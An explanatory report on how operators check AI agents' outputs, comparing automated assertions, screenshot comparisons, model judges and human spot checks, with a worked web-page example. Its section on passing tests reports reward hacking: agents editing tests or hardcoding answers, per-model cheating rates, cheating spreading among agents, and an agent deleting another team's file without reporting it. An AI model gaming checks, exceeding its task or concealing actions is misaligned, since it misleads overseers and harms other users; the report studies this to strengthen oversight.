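# Human Spot-Checking and Automated Tests in Supervising AI Agents

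## What automated tests and human spot checks do

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and delivers a result. This result is called its output, and may be a web page, a change to a program or a written report. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, says there is no consensus on how to define an agent. It instead describes features that agents commonly share, which are that they plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

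Agents produce work faster than people can read it. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an article by a specialist who helps companies modernise old software, gives an example. A customer had 150 modules written in COBOL, a decades-old business programming language, and picked one for an agent to document. In five minutes, the agent wrote more than 2,500 words. The customer's experts skimmed the first ten or twenty lines, found them right, and said the document looked good at first glance. A thorough reading would have taken hours, even though this was one of the easier modules.

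Operators run automated checks on every output and have people spot-check some of them. An automated check is any test that a machine runs on an output, from a fixed rule to the judgement of another AI model. In a spot check, a person inspects a sample drawn from all the outputs.

### Defects, recall and false alarms

A defect is a property of an output that its users would want corrected, such as a wrong price, a dead link, or a heading that runs over a photograph. Because this definition depends on what users want and not on test results, an output can pass every test and still be defective, and a test can reject an output that has no defects. An escaped defect is one that every check missed and that reached users. The defect rate is the share of outputs with at least one defect. Unless stated otherwise, it refers to outputs that have already passed the automated tests.

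Any checker, human or machine, either flags or passes each output. Each output is either defective or sound, so there are four possible results.

| | Defective | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Caught defect | False alarm |
| **Passed** | Missed defect | Correct pass |

Recall is the share of real defects that the checker finds. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. Neither number means much alone, because a checker that flags everything has perfect recall but saves no work.

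Missed defects are harder to discover than false alarms. Operators routinely discover false alarms because someone looks at the flagged page and finds it fine. A missed defect looks just like a correct pass until a person inspects the page or a user complains.

### Three kinds of automated check

The simplest automated check is a fixed assertion, a condition written by a programmer that the output either meets or does not. Playwright's *Assertions*, part of the documentation for a browser-based web testing tool, lists dozens of these conditions, such as whether the page has a certain title, a button is visible, a field contains certain text, or the server returned an "OK" status. Because pages load in pieces, the tool retries many of them for five seconds by default before it reports a failure. A pass shows only that the specified condition was met, for example that the "Order" button is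 enabled.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of an agent's work from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the assertion should check the outcome, which is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

Some automated tests need no list of conditions because they compare the output with a saved earlier version and report any difference. Playwright's *Visual comparisons* describes how this works for screenshots. On the first run, the tool takes screenshots until two in a row match, saves the last one as the reference and reports that none existed before. Later runs compare the page with that image pixel by pixel, and the programmer can set how many pixels may differ. Some tolerance helps because the same page can look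 slightly different on another operating system, on other hardware, or even on a laptop running on battery power. The method suits pages that should stay the same. It is of little use for a page an agent has just made, because the only available reference is the page itself, including any faults.

For new and open-ended work, operators use a model judge, an AI model that grades an output or looks for faults in it. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, includes the instructions for one. The judge receives the user's request and a screenshot of a web application, but not the source code. It gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10, with a brief justification, based on whether the application accomplishes the task and whether its layout, colours and typography are good.

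Other judges work from more detailed criteria. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), three models scored screen designs that agents had made in Figma, a professional design program. The models had no reference design to compare with and used 22 written criteria, such as alignment, reading order, consistency between screens and the naming of layers in the file. Professional designers separately compared pairs of the designs without knowing which agent had made which. The models' scores favoured the same design as the professionals in 76.58% of comparisons, against about 50% expected by chance. That is respectable, but picking the better of two designs is easier than finding what is wrong with one, which is mostly what a check on finished pages has to do.

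Code-based graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject valid variations that the programmer did not foresee. A model judge can handle such variations, but it costs more, may grade the same output differently on a second run, and needs calibration against human graders. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed code where possible, model judges where necessary or where the task requires flexibility, and human graders judiciously for additional validation.

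### Where the right answer comes from

Each of these checks compares the output with the right result, so the checker needs some way to know what the right result is. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies in which language models write or judge software tests, illustrate the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, a tester can't tell whether that is correct without the rule that a year divisible by 100 is not a leap year unless it is also divisible by 400. Testers call the part of a test that supplies this verdict the oracle. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines an oracle more formally, as something that takes a test and a particular revision of a program and gives the result the test should have on that revision.

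If a test's oracle, the answer it treats as correct, is wrong or too narrow, the test will give wrong results even if it runs reliably. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, for example, initially scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher looked into the failures and found several problems, including a grader that expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved chance, so no one could reproduce the expected result exactly. The score rose to 95% after the faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive software setup, which suggests that at least some of the recorded failures were false alarms.

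Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend any verdict. One would defend an assertion that each page must have a title by citing a requirement that somebody wrote, and a screenshot comparison by citing the earlier version of the page. The comparison therefore counts any flaw already in that version as correct.

Model judges need more thought, because the term doesn't specify what their verdicts are based on. The judges in *FigmaEval* had criteria grounded in the work of professional designers. The judge in *BoT-GRPO* can refer to the user's request when it rates whether the application does its job. When it rates "high aesthetic quality", it has only what the model absorbed in training, so an operator who disputes the score has no reference to check it against.

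Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 35 drew their verdicts mainly from a written description of what the software should do, 17 from the existing code or its tests, and 17 from the model's own knowledge. Just over half used no specification at all. Tests without a specification work even where nobody has written down what the software should do, but their results are harder to defend when someone challenges them. Mughal and Bilal offer this as a conceptual point about trust and did not measure error rates. They also acknowledge that a bad specification can be worse in practice than a well-tested reference program.

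There may also be more than one right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* points out that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. Such differences matter a good deal when judging whether a page looks right, but hardly at all when checking whether it has a title.

### What a person can do

Most discussions of oversight include a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers several different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on the progress and limits of agents, stresses that the person sees different information in each position. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, while someone who sees every command may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. An operator who wants to check agents' work has four arrangements to distinguish.

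An agent can stop and ask a person to approve an action before it proceeds, for instance before it deletes a database or makes a payment. This request is called an approval prompt. IMDA describes a range of approaches, from a human who approves every action to one who approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. Because the person judges a proposed action before the result exists, approval can prevent an irreversible mistake but cannot establish that the result is good.

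A person can inspect every output and decide whether it goes out. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, call someone in this position a gate, because the process cannot produce anything without them. They contrast this with a person "on the loop", who stands outside the process and can correct what comes out of it. In their view, a gate who approves outputs as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Inspecting every output is the safest arrangement when the reviewer really looks, but it takes many hours.

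In a spot check, a person inspects a sample of an AI's output. For three months, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who worked in roughly this way, overseeing an AI learning assistant used by 159 students on a university statistics course. The tutors' job included reviewing conversation logs and giving feedback on at least five a week. Most of what the assistant wrote reached students without a tutor reading it first. A spot check can also take place before release, while the rest of the batch is held.

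Finally, a person can be assigned to review only the outputs that a machine flags. This concentrates the reviewer's time on suspicious outputs, but the reviewer sees only the top row of the table above, caught defects and false alarms, and never sees a defect that the machine missed. If the automated checks cannot detect a certain fault, the queue of flagged pages will look the same whether there are no such faults or hundreds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, raises the related worry that, as AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

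A sample drawn from all outputs is particularly useful because it includes some that the machine passed. Mughal and Bilal needed to check such outputs when they gathered studies for their review. They had a language model sort 2,245 publication records by title and abstract, and it kept 178 and discarded 2,067. In this case a relevant study corresponds to a defect and keeping it corresponds to flagging it, so the discards are the outputs that the machine passed. Two people then screened all 178 kept records and a random 207 of the discards without seeing the model's decisions. They settled on 115 relevant records, of which the model had kept 114, a recall of 99.1%.

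If Mughal and Bilal had read only the 178 records that the model kept, its recall would have looked perfect. Even 99.1% is a little high. The one miss turned up in a tenth of the discards, which suggests about ten misses among all the discards and puts recall over all 2,245 records nearer 92%. A single miss is weak evidence, and Mughal and Bilal's own range for relevant studies among the 1,860 discards that nobody reread is roughly 0 to 50.

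How the sample is chosen also matters. Microsoft treats an expert's review of one module as proof of accuracy for that module only, whereas a representative sample gives a correction rate for the whole body of work. The customer with the COBOL programs had picked its module because it was "fairly isolated", so even a careful reading of the agent's 2,500 words would have revealed little about how the agent handled less isolated modules.

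### A running example

Suppose that a company's agents make 2,000 web pages a week that pass all of its automated tests. The company is invented, and so are its figures:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Pages a week that pass the automated tests | 2,000 |
| Time to review one page | 3 minutes |
| Cost of an hour of review | $60 |
| Cost of one escaped defect | $100 |
| Share of defects that a reviewer finds on the pages inspected | 70% |

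Reviewing all 2,000 pages at 3 minutes each takes 100 hours a week, the work of two and a half full-time people, and costs $6,000 at $3 a page. The reviewer checks pages before they go live, so the company avoids the $100 cost of each defect the reviewer finds. Repairs are assumed to be free for simplicity. Because the reviewer's recall is 70%, three in ten defects would still reach users even if the company paid for all 100 hours.

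The table has no entry for the defect rate. The company does not know it, because every one of the 2,000 pages passed.

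## What passing the tests leaves unchecked

Passing the tests rules out only the faults they could have caught, so the company needs to know which faults those are. The evidence on this is best for code, because programmers have tested software automatically for decades and researchers can compare test results with the judgments of the software's maintainers.

### Listing what a test suite settles

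A test suite, the full set of tests for a program, checks how the program behaves only on the inputs that the tests use. A reviewer can find what the suite leaves unchecked by listing everything people need from the program and looking for items whose absence wouldn't make any test fail. If the reviewer is unsure about an item, they can break that part of the program on purpose and run the suite. If every test still passes, the suite doesn't cover that item.

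For code, a good list of items already exists. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026) presents a benchmark that the AI coding company built with more than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and set out what a change must satisfy before they would merge it into the project. The first column below lists the six headings as given by AI Beat (2026), a website on AI, and the other columns apply them to an ordinary test suite.

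| What the maintainer needs | What a pass settles | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | The change works on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| No damage to existing features | Features with tests still work, if someone ran those tests | Features without tests |
| A clean build and consistent formatting | Nothing, unless separate tools check them | Build warnings, formatting |
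| Sound new tests | The agent's new tests pass on its new code | Whether they would detect the original bug |
| Limited scope | Nothing | Edits to files that the agent had no reason to touch |
| Code quality | Nothing | Whether another programmer can understand and extend the code |

### How a defective output passes

The simplest case is a requirement that nobody wrote a test for. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks on 150 programming tasks that involved security. In one task, the program built an operating-system command from text that came from outside the program, so an attacker could insert their own command. The agent added a check on the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. Every test passed because the tests used only harmless text.

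Bai and colleagues collected 1,030 valid runs. In 252 of them, a security scan or a risk score flagged code that had passed the functional tests, and manual review confirmed 170 of these as real failures. Of the 170, the agent had left out a protection that the task called for in 82, introduced a new vulnerability while making the repair in 52, and attempted a defence that an attacker could get around in 36. These figures don't give a failure rate for today's agents, because every run used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the researchers picked tasks to cover many kinds of failure, without aiming for a representative sample. But a test with harmless inputs can't detect a missing defence, whoever wrote the code.

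A test can also repeat the agent's misunderstanding, since agents often write the tests along with the code. If an agent writing the leap-year function treats every fourth year as a leap year, its function will return "true" for 1900 and its test will expect "true". The test will pass because it agrees with the code, even though 1900 was not a leap year.

Agents write respectable tests by outward measures. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 204,673 test files from open-source projects, most of them written by agents. It classed an assertion as strong if it checks something specific, such as an exact value. By that measure, 85.4% of agents' assertions were strong, compared with 88.1% of humans'. Agents tried nearly twice the variety of edge cases, such as empty lists and zeros, but their tests also contained more of the patterns that make results vary between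 runs. These measures concern only the form of the tests. An assertion that a result equals 5 counts as strong whether or not 5 is the right answer, so the mistaken leap-year test would score well.

FrontierCode includes a partial remedy, which the software company Hyrax (2026) describes on its blog. The grader runs the agent's new tests on the original, unfixed code, where they should fail. Tests that also pass there can't detect the bug. The method catches these, but it can miss a test that checks for the wrong thing. If the original function returned "false" for every year, the mistaken test for 1900 would fail on the old code and pass on the new, as the method requires. Finding the error requires checking the test against an outside source, such as the written rule about centuries.

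Other faults lie outside what the tests cover. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents fix real problems reported in open-source software, runs only the modified test files and not the project's full suite. In *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, pakodas cites a study from ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference, in which 7.2% to 8.4% of the changes that the benchmark had accepted failed the full suite. Those faults are easy to catch because someone only has to run the existing tests. Faults are harder to catch in files that an agent produces and nobody thought to test. Some of the vulnerabilities that Bai and colleagues found were in configuration files and build scripts that the agents had added alongside the code.

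Finally, the agent may make the test pass without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. An agent could write a function that returns the expected answer for the one input in the test, edit the test itself, or look the answer up. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed records of agents' benchmark runs and confirmed cases of successful cheating, including agents that solved tasks with information they were not meant to have.

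How often agents cheat varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. All four models came out in November 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a highest rate of 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

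At these rates, 0.8% of the invented company's 2,000 weekly pages would be 16 and 18.6% would be 372. The rates may not carry over at all, because Gray Swan's figures are averages over 25 scenarios and its definition of cheating is wider than fooling a test. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

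Whether agents cheat may depend on the acceptance rule as well as the model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Cheating then spread among them. One precaution is to keep some tests where the agent can neither read nor change them. FrontierCode's graders use held-out tests of this kind together with the maintainers' written criteria, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description of the current version by the research group Epoch AI.

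### What maintainers thought of code that passed

In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much tests leave unchecked. It recruited four active maintainers of open-source projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which people had tried to remove faulty tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

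The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and did not know whether a person or an agent had written each change. They either accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason.

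Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written for the same tasks and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treated this rate as the ceiling and divided each agent's acceptance rate by it, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points below their scores from the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. In METR's summary, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

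Strict reviewing alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test results. The maintainers did reject a third of the human work that their own projects had once merged, so a rejection is weak evidence of a defect, and some rejections only reflect disagreement between reviewers. But they also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge, and they put about 85% of the human changes at 80% or more, so most of their objections to human work were about finishing touches. When METR counted every change above that 80% mark as a success, which is a fairly low bar, the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

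Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes ranged from poor style to damage to other code to failure to solve the reported problem. The last is the most worrying, since the tests were meant to establish that the problem was solved. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes with faults in their core function. With Claude 4 Opus, much of the work that would earlier have failed the tests passed and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

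METR cautions that it studied only part of one benchmark, with one software setup for the agents. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic tools, the problems were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a human change from years ago. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, because they had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. However, it asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

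The agents in METR's study are also more than a year old now. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, which would suggest a widening gap, but that result weakens when METR leaves out models that were not the best of their time. It doesn't show how large the gap is for an agent released this autumn. FrontierCode is a newer attempt at the same question, and its grades already include the maintainers' criteria. The safest conclusion from METR's study is that a large gap can exist even when the tests are public, widely used and screened by people, which is probably more scrutiny than the company's own tests have had.

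### Whether a model reviewer can fill the gap

One option is to have another AI model review what the tests can't judge. For code, this works better than it did a year ago. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CRBugBench to find out whether software could be released with little or no human review (*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*). They searched project histories for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each bug back to the change that introduced it. This gave 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private code collections at one company.

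The reviewing agent receives the project as it stood at the time and the change with its title and description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three model judges decide by majority vote whether any of them matches the known bug. On the public tasks, the best agent, using Claude Opus 5, included the bug in its first five findings 71.9% of the time. The best result with Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older, was 47.7%. A review with Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

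That is a large improvement, and labs have released newer models since. But the figure only measures recall on bugs that somebody eventually noticed, because the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has noticed. It also doesn't count false alarms. Opus 5 produced about six findings per change, at most a few of which concern the known bug, and CRBugBench does not measure how many of the others were worth a developer's time.

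Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and people together with the best agent caught 82.1%. These two numbers mostly reflect how the benchmark was built. Human reviewers found about half of its bugs before the change went in and missed the rest, so the human score had to be about 50%. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people missed. This is the informative number, and by that measure a model reviewer adds a great deal to a human one.

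On the private code, scores fell by up to 25.5%, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Finding the rest required knowing the project, reading distant files, or running the program. Across all the public tasks, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the change as for other bugs. The odds were less than half as high for usability bugs as for functional ones, which matters to anyone who wants to use such a reviewer on web pages.

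Agents that missed the bug had usually looked in the right place. The leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their effort reading and searching, and rarely ran the code. Some believed incorrect descriptions of it. In one task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a comment in the code and the description of the change both described behavior that the code didn't implement, but every model still endorsed the code.

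A rule that appears nowhere in the material is even harder to check. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of a handful of short functions and had models review each function five times. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. Zietsman then chose bugs that break a trade's conventions. At first the descriptions inside the code stated the convention, so the model could compare the code against it. With neutral descriptions, Claude still found three of the five bugs every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, a method of interpolating interest rates that is ordinary mathematics but not what bond markets use. In all five runs it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the code correct.

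Using models from several companies helped only in part. Zietsman gave five further functions to Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q to review. One function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini flagged the error in every run, while Claude stated in every run that the swapped values were the official rule. Another function broke the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis, and none of the four models found this error in any of their 20 runs.

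Two reviewers who each miss 30% of defects will together miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they have the same blind spots. Zietsman argues that models trained on similar material are closer to having the same blind spots, and that a second model helps much less than a written rule to check against. In his experiments, tests written from the correct rules caught every planted bug. He admits that the comparison favors the tests, because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. The experiments are also far too small to give a rate, but they show convincingly that several reviewers can agree and all be wrong. The problem is worst for an operator's unpublished house rules, since no model can have learned them in training.

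Many software projects now contain instruction files that tell AI agents which conventions to follow and which commands to run. Ordinary tests can't establish whether these instructions are true or necessary, so review is the only safeguard. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a separate study from Peking University, examined 2,870 proposed changes to such files and found that about 72% received no substantive review. One file told agents to build with a version of a programming language that did not yet exist.

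The researchers gathered 1,962 concerns from past reviews and checked them against the files, the discussions and what the author did next. They then gave three widely used AI reviewers the same changes and access to the whole project, and the AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns. In the past reviews, about a quarter of people's concerns were about whether the instructions were complete and correct, compared with about 5% of AI reviewers' concerns. AI reviewers focused far more on surface structure than people did.

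The 1.3% to 3.9% match rate is much lower than CRBugBench's 71.9%, but the two figures measure different things. A confirmed bug is a fairly definite target, while a concern that an instruction is unnecessary is one of many a careful reviewer might raise, and an AI reviewer gets no credit for making a different valid point. The low rate therefore doesn't measure how many defects models find. Even so, matches this rare suggest that a model would be a poor substitute for a human reviewer on questions such as whether a paragraph should be included.

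### When tests reject good work

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's researchers then examined these with help from investigating agents, and five experienced engineers separately reviewed each one. The researchers and their agents found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

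A single test suite can easily be too strict in some places and too lax in others. Some tests required a particular way of writing the code that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected changes that worked. Others enforced requirements that nobody could have inferred. The engineers chose the opposite fault, tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

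METR found much less of this. The tests had rejected valid work in one of the 27 tasks for which its maintainers looked at rejected changes. That sample is small, and much of the difference may be because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for this fault. At the company, a test that requires the words "Order now" would reject a good page whose button reads "Buy now". Such mistakes can't show up among the 2,000 pages that passed, so agents will keep redoing sound work unless someone also looks at a few of the rejected pages.

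### A coverage list for the web pages

Here is how the company might list what its tests establish. The company and its tests are invented, but each gap corresponds to one of the problems above.

| What is needed | Current check | What a pass leaves open | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page describes the right product | The page loads and has a title | Whether the title and text belong to this product | Compare the title with the product list |
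| The price is right | The price field contains a number | Whether it is the current price | Compare it with the price database |
| Customers can order | The "Order" button is enabled | Whether an order arrives | Place a test order and look for it in the order database |
| Links lead to the right place | Each link opens a page | Whether it is the page the link promises | Have a person follow the links |
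| The page follows house rules, such as showing prices with tax | None | Everything | Write the rules down; test those a program can check and give a model judge the rest |
| Older pages still work | None; the tests open only the new page | Damage from edits to shared files | Rerun the tests on older pages |
| The agent did the work | The agent runs the tests itself and can edit them | Whether it changed a test or wrote the page to suit one | Keep the tests out of its reach and run them separately |
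| The text is true and useful | A model judge reads it | Claims that depend on knowledge the judge lacks | Supply product facts; have a person read a sample |
| The page looks right | A model judge scores a screenshot | Visual faults that the judge overlooks | Have a person look at a sample |

The company should start with the steps that take little work. A programmer might need an afternoon to write a test that compares prices with the price database, and the test would then cover all 2,000 pages every week. A reviewer who looks up prices by hand covers only the pages in the sample, and has three minutes per page for all the checks. Once the new tests are running, the reviewer can stop routinely checking titles and prices, and use that time to check where the links lead, whether the text is true and how the page looks.

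## Why visual and aesthetic defects escape automated checks

Suppose the product photograph covers the "Order" button on one of the company's 2,000 pages. The title, price and links are correct. An assertion, a screenshot comparison and a model judge can each pass this page, for different reasons.

### What an assertion reads

To display a page, a browser first turns the page's code into a tree of elements, such as headings, images and buttons, and then works out where to draw each one. Most assertions check only the tree. If something is drawn on top of an "Order" button, the button is still in the tree, enabled and correctly labelled, so the assertion passes. *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?* (Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for snapshot tests, which save the structure of part of a page and compare later versions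 with it. These tests can't catch a shifted layout or a styling error.

Programmers can write tests that catch some of these defects. A test that clicks where the button should be will hit the photograph instead and fail. A script can also read the position and size of every element and report any two that overlap. But many overlaps are intended, such as a "Sale" badge on a photograph or a menu that opens over the text, so the script needs a list of exceptions. And few programmers would think to test whether the letters in a caption touch.

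### Comparing a page with an earlier picture

A screenshot comparison checks what the browser drew, so it would catch the covered button if it had an approved screenshot of the page with the button visible. Such comparisons catch a lot. Watanabe and colleagues examined 307 proposed code changes in 103 open-source projects that used Chromatic, a screenshot comparison service, and sorted 189 issues it had raised. About 40% involved layout, 28% the appearance of elements such as boxes and borders, and 15% colour. In 17 cases, something had disappeared from the page. One unwanted colour change came from an earlier edit to seemingly unrelated files, and few people would have written a test for that.

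The comparison works only if there is a correct approved picture, though. In another of these projects, according to the developer who looked into it, the approved picture accidentally showed a column that was too wide, so the comparison flagged the correct layout as a change. And a page that an agent has just made has no approved picture until a person inspects it, which is the work the company hoped to avoid.

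*XBIDetective* (Grewal, Graham and colleagues, 2025) presents a substitute that works for some faults. The tool, built with Mozilla, opens a website in both Firefox and Chrome and has a model look for differences, so each browser serves as the reference for the other. It takes five screenshots a second apart and overlays them to recognise parts of the page that are meant to move. In a run over 1,695 websites, it correctly ignored changing advertisements but struggled with pop-ups and with elements that changed on every reload. The method suits browser developers, who are looking for errors in the browser. It would not help with the covered button, because both browsers would draw the photograph on top.

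Even with a good reference, someone has to decide how much difference to tolerate. *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes to web pages into 37 types. Thirty, such as a missing button or a new price, matter to a reviewer. The other seven, such as a slight shift in position or an updated date, do not. The number of changed pixels doesn't separate the two groups. A 1280 by 720 screenshot has 921,600 pixels, and one wrong digit in a price might change 150 of them, less than 0.02%. Moving a paragraph down by one pixel might change several thousand. A threshold strict enough to catch the wrong price will therefore also flag the harmless shift.

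Teams that set a strict threshold spend more time on review, because a person must decide whether each flagged difference was intended. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to describe changes in words were far more selective than pixel comparison in ignoring harmless changes, though they still had trouble describing the changes that mattered. Such models would help a company with many existing pages to protect, but they still need an earlier picture of each page for comparison.

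### Faults, inconsistencies and choices

A model judge can evaluate a page from a single screenshot, without an earlier one for comparison. It has to determine whether something unusual is a fault or a deliberate choice, and the difficulty depends on what evidence could show that the page is wrong.

| Kind of visual defect | Example | What one could cite |
|---|---|---|
| Display fault | A photograph covers a button; text runs off the screen | The screen itself, since this is wrong in any design |
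| Break with the page's own style | One square button among rounded ones | The other buttons on the page |
| Matter of taste | The page looks crowded, or the colours look dull | A style guide if there is one, otherwise somebody's judgement |

Even display faults depend partly on what the designer intended. For *UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), design experts labelled 4,759 pages from Chinese-language apps for six kinds of display defect. Their guidelines, in the paper's supplement, list many exceptions. A card cut off at the edge of the screen is a defect unless the row scrolls sideways. Text that overflows its container counts only if a viewer can see where the container ends. Three dots at the end of a long product title are normal, but on a button, or after a word of four letters or fewer, they are a defect. These rules are familiar to designers, but a judge given only a still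 picture has to infer that a row scrolls.

Xiang and colleagues also tested models on these pages, and the models did poorly. The average F1 score was 0.20 for overflowing text and 0.31 for overlapping containers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of flags that are right. The models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5, were from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are out of date.

### What current judges find on a single screenshot

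Newer and more detailed evidence comes from *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by researchers at the phone maker OPPO. It tests whether a model can find everything wrong with a phone screen from the screenshot alone. To be sure of the right answers, the researchers started with sound pages and used a program to break one thing in each page's code. The program might make a title run off the screen, give one button sharp corners, or replace a switch with one from another phone maker's design. It recorded which element it had changed and where that element appeared on the screen.

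The main test has 2,765 screenshots. The 607 clean ones are 120 real phone screens and 487 model-generated pages. A judge gets credit for a fault only if it draws a box around the right element. Sun and colleagues' "general faults" correspond roughly to the display faults above, and the other faults are breaks with the page's own style, including parts taken from another design.

| Judge | General faults found | Style breaks found | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated screens flagged |
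|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% | 41% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45% | 32% | 38% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 49% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 26% | 38% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31% | 17% | 50% | 45% |
| ProofJudge, a small trained critic | 59% | 25% | 2% | 9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 found the most faults of any frontier model, about half of each kind. But it also flagged 82% of the clean generated screens, so its flags are very weak evidence that a generated screen is faulty. Gemini 4 Argon raised the fewest false alarms of the five frontier models but still flagged nearly one in five clean screens.

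Some of these false alarms might come from labeling errors in the benchmark, since a generated page can have faults that nobody put there. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 with the wrong label, either because a "clean" page had a fault or because the program's change was invisible or looked fine. Leaving those items out changed no judge's F1 score by more than 0.01 and did not change the ranking, so most of the false alarms do seem to be the judges' mistakes.

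A separate test of text layout shows that AI judges confuse design choices with faults. Its 367 faults included words broken in the middle, labels whose letters touch, and single labels with wider spacing than their neighbours. The test also included 71 pages on which every label of a kind had the same unusual spacing, which a designer could well have intended. Gemini 4 Argon flagged 56% of these pages, GPT-6.1 Sol 68% and Claude Opus 5.5 96%. Argon found 86% of the broken words but only 17% of the labels with touching letters, while Sol found 100% and 27%.

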